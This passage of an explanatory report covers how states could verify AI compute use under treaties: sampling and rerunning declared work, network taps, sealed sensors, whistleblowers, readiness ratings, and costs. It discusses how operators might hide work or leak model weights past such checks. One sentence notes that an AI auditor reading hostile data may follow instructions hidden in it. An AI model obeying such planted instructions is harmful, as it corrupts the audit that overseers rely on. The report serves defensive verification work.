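| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95.0% |

For 95% confidence, the verifier needs about 3/f checks, however much work the operator declares. Checking therefore takes less computing if the work is divided into smaller segments. When f is 1%, the verifier needs to check about 300 segments. If a month of training on 100,000 H100s is divided into 10,000 segments, 300 of them are 3% of the work, or a month's computing on 3,000 chips. If it is divided into a million segments, 300 of them are a month's computing on 30 chips.

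This saves computing but requires more storage. With the common optimizer described earlier, a full checkpoint of a model with 70 billion parameters takes about 1.1 terabytes. Ten thousand checkpoints would take 11,000 terabytes, and a million would take 1.1 million terabytes. If replay were exact, the operator could keep only the hashes and a few checkpoints, and recreate the others when the verifier asked for them.

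The formula holds only if every check of a false segment detects it. If checks catch only half of the false segments they examine, the chance of detecting a 1% violation with 300 checks falls from 95% to 78%. Honest segments may also fail for technical reasons. If one in 1,000 does, 300 checks have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. Cankaya warns that a cheater could blame its violations on malfunctions, while a verifier who treated every fault as cheating would soon destroy the agreement. The two sides need to decide in advance what happens after a failed check.

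Some deceptions also involve very few false segments. An operator who joins two genuine training runs may create only one false transition in 10,000 segments, and 300 checks have a 3% chance of finding it. Running a low-compute test on every segment works better here, such as looking for abrupt jumps in how much the weights change.

### Why samples of declared work miss undeclared work

All these percentages refer to segments that the operator has declared. In the 64-chip cluster from the beginning, a verifier could rerun every segment of all three jobs and find no errors while the unregistered ninth server supplied 5,760 chip-hours for something else. More samples would not reveal that work, just as sampling a purchase ledger cannot find chips that nobody entered. Sampling tests whether the declared work is correct, and a clean result can give false comfort that the records are complete.

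The verifier could instead pick a chip and a minute at random from the chip register and ask the operator to show what the chip was doing. If hidden work took up 1% of the registered chips' time, 300 draws would have a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. The operator might still falsely answer "idle", so the verifier would need a sealed meter or a similar record to check the answer. This method can detect missing entries for registered chips, but not work on unregistered chips such as those in the ninth server.

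### Cankaya's design for rival states

A 2026 working draft by Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combines taps, hashes and re-execution in a system that engineers could add to existing data centres. The system is meant for rival states that do not trust each other's chips. People have to guard the building, install the taps and inspect the cables, so the draft assumes that the verifier already knows where the chips are and treats finding undeclared sites as a separate task.

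1. The operator places a group of servers, perhaps with a few hundred accelerators, behind links that all pass through taps.
2. The taps turn the traffic into hashes, which go to both sides. The operator recalculates them to make sure that the taps have sent nothing else.
3. The operator stores the original traffic and notes which hashes belong to which piece of work.
4. Later, the verifier selects hashes at random. The operator feeds the matching data into an isolated room inside the data centre.
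5. At least three small clusters in the room rerun the work and check it against the rules. The operator trusts one of them, the verifier another, and a third party the third. A result leaves the room only if they agree.

The verifier samples from what the taps recorded rather than from what the operator declared. Once a hash has left the site, the operator cannot drop the corresponding entry without failing the check. An undeclared job that sends its results over a tapped link therefore leaves traffic records that the operator has to explain.

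A job that avoids the link is harder to catch. Servers can leak data through radio waves or power lines, and Cankaya aims to keep such leaks below kilobits a second, since eliminating them is much harder. At one kilobit a second, leaking the 140 gigabytes of weights of a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 35 years, but leaking a 10,000-token answer of about 40 kilobytes would take just over five minutes. The limit would therefore protect against the theft of a newly trained model much better than against a few secret uses of an existing one.

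The design also suits inference better than training, because pods that train together exchange far more data than pods that serve users. Monitoring training would require either a perimeter around the whole cluster or taps on much faster links.

Much of the necessary equipment has civilian precedents. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse, for example, used 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp its trading traffic. But Cankaya wants the filter that removes hidden signals from network traffic to be built in fixed circuits, which nobody has done yet, and determined attackers have not yet tried to defeat the isolated room. Cankaya invites readers to find mistakes in the draft.

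### Whistleblowers and interviews

People can reveal work that no device recorded, including work at a site the verifier has never heard of. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has declared. Employees would also meet the verifier regularly in person, which would make it harder for the employer to stop anyone from speaking. Rewards and anonymous reporting could also encourage employees to report violations. Interviews may expose a violation by accident, when colleagues give inconsistent accounts.

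Large projects involve many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. These counts leave out most of the people who built or maintained the data centres. If 50 people knew of a violation and each had an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 64%. With five people, it would be 10%. The real chance could be lower, because a government would choose loyal people and watch them.

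Automation may reduce the number of people who need to know, but Baker and colleagues expect that some would remain, such as managers and construction workers. These people may also protect the technical checks, because replacing a sensor or secretly altering a chip's design requires accomplices. Several employees at a chip company would normally learn of a changed design through the company's own approval procedures.

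National intelligence services can look for violations without the operator's cooperation. Baker and colleagues point out that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from these services. However, the services' evidence is hard to share, and a state without a strong service would have to rely on another state's word.

### Which checks are ready

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy rates 20 hardware-related mechanisms on a scale from deployable now to speculative. The deployable ones include cloud billing records, coarse power monitoring, physical inspections and export controls. On-chip metering, proof of training and hardware off-switches, which Ansari considers the most necessary for treaties, still need research and development.

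| Check | What a pass supports | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | This chip is running approved software | In commercial use, but Ansari rates versions fit for governance as needing R&D |
| Network taps | Traffic fits the declared work | Recording equipment exists, secure taps and analysis do not |
| Sealed power sensors | Chips were active or idle when claimed | Sensors exist, sealed designs were an open problem in 2025 |
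| Communication limits | Groups could not easily train together | Near-term for cluster size, speculative on chips |
| Rerunning training | Declared steps give the declared model | Limited experiments, needs R&D |
| Rerunning inference | The declared model gave the declared answers | Small-scale experiments |
| Physical inspection | Declared equipment is present and intact | Deployable now |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | No witness has revealed a violation | Could start soon, reliability unclear |

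A rating can go out of date quickly. Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested workload classifiers against deliberate evasion, and Rahman and Tajdari published such tests two months later. Hardware changes more slowly. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work began in April 2026, they would be in wide use sometime between late 2031 and 2034. By then, chip manufacturing may no longer be concentrated in a few companies that governments can persuade to cooperate.

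Cankaya would avoid the delay by not relying on chips that both sides trust. Arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build trusted electronics for nuclear inspections and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Cankaya's separate taps and duplicated clusters are meant to take weeks or months to install. That timeline is a target for a system that still has missing parts, so it is not directly comparable with Ansari's estimate. Still, the argument for starting with equipment outside the chip is strong. Baker and colleagues would develop both trusted chips and outside equipment, since an operator would then have to defeat two unrelated kinds of check.

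### Confidentiality and cost

More assurance usually requires someone to store or examine more secrets. Rerunning inference requires the operator to keep users' prompts for as long as the verifier may ask about them. Rerunning training exposes weights, data and code to machines that the verifier partly controls. Releasing only a "pass" or "fail" result protects these secrets but gives the verifier little help in understanding a failure. Baker and colleagues consider letting human inspectors see some intermediate results, perhaps while keeping the inspectors isolated from the outside world. AI auditors are another possibility because the operator could have their memory wiped afterwards, but an auditor that reads hostile data may follow instructions hidden in it.

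Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10% of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. At $30,000 each, 100,000 H100s cost $3 billion, so the budget would be under $300 million, and ideally under $30 million. Nobody has built the whole system, so its cost is unknown. A cheaper version might use fewer taps and sensors, but larger unmonitored groups would make it easier for the operator to hide work.

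Zero-knowledge proofs could remove much of the conflict over secrecy, because they let an operator prove that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing its private inputs. Cankaya cites an experiment in which proving one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds on an A100, or about 108 proofs per GPU per day. In Cankaya's example, a company with 200,000 GPUs answers 17 billion requests a day. If it set aside 100 GPUs for proofs and every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules, which still allows up to 4.8 million violations a day. The proofs also do not yet reproduce exactly what the chips calculated, because they use whole-number arithmetic while AI chips use rounded decimals.
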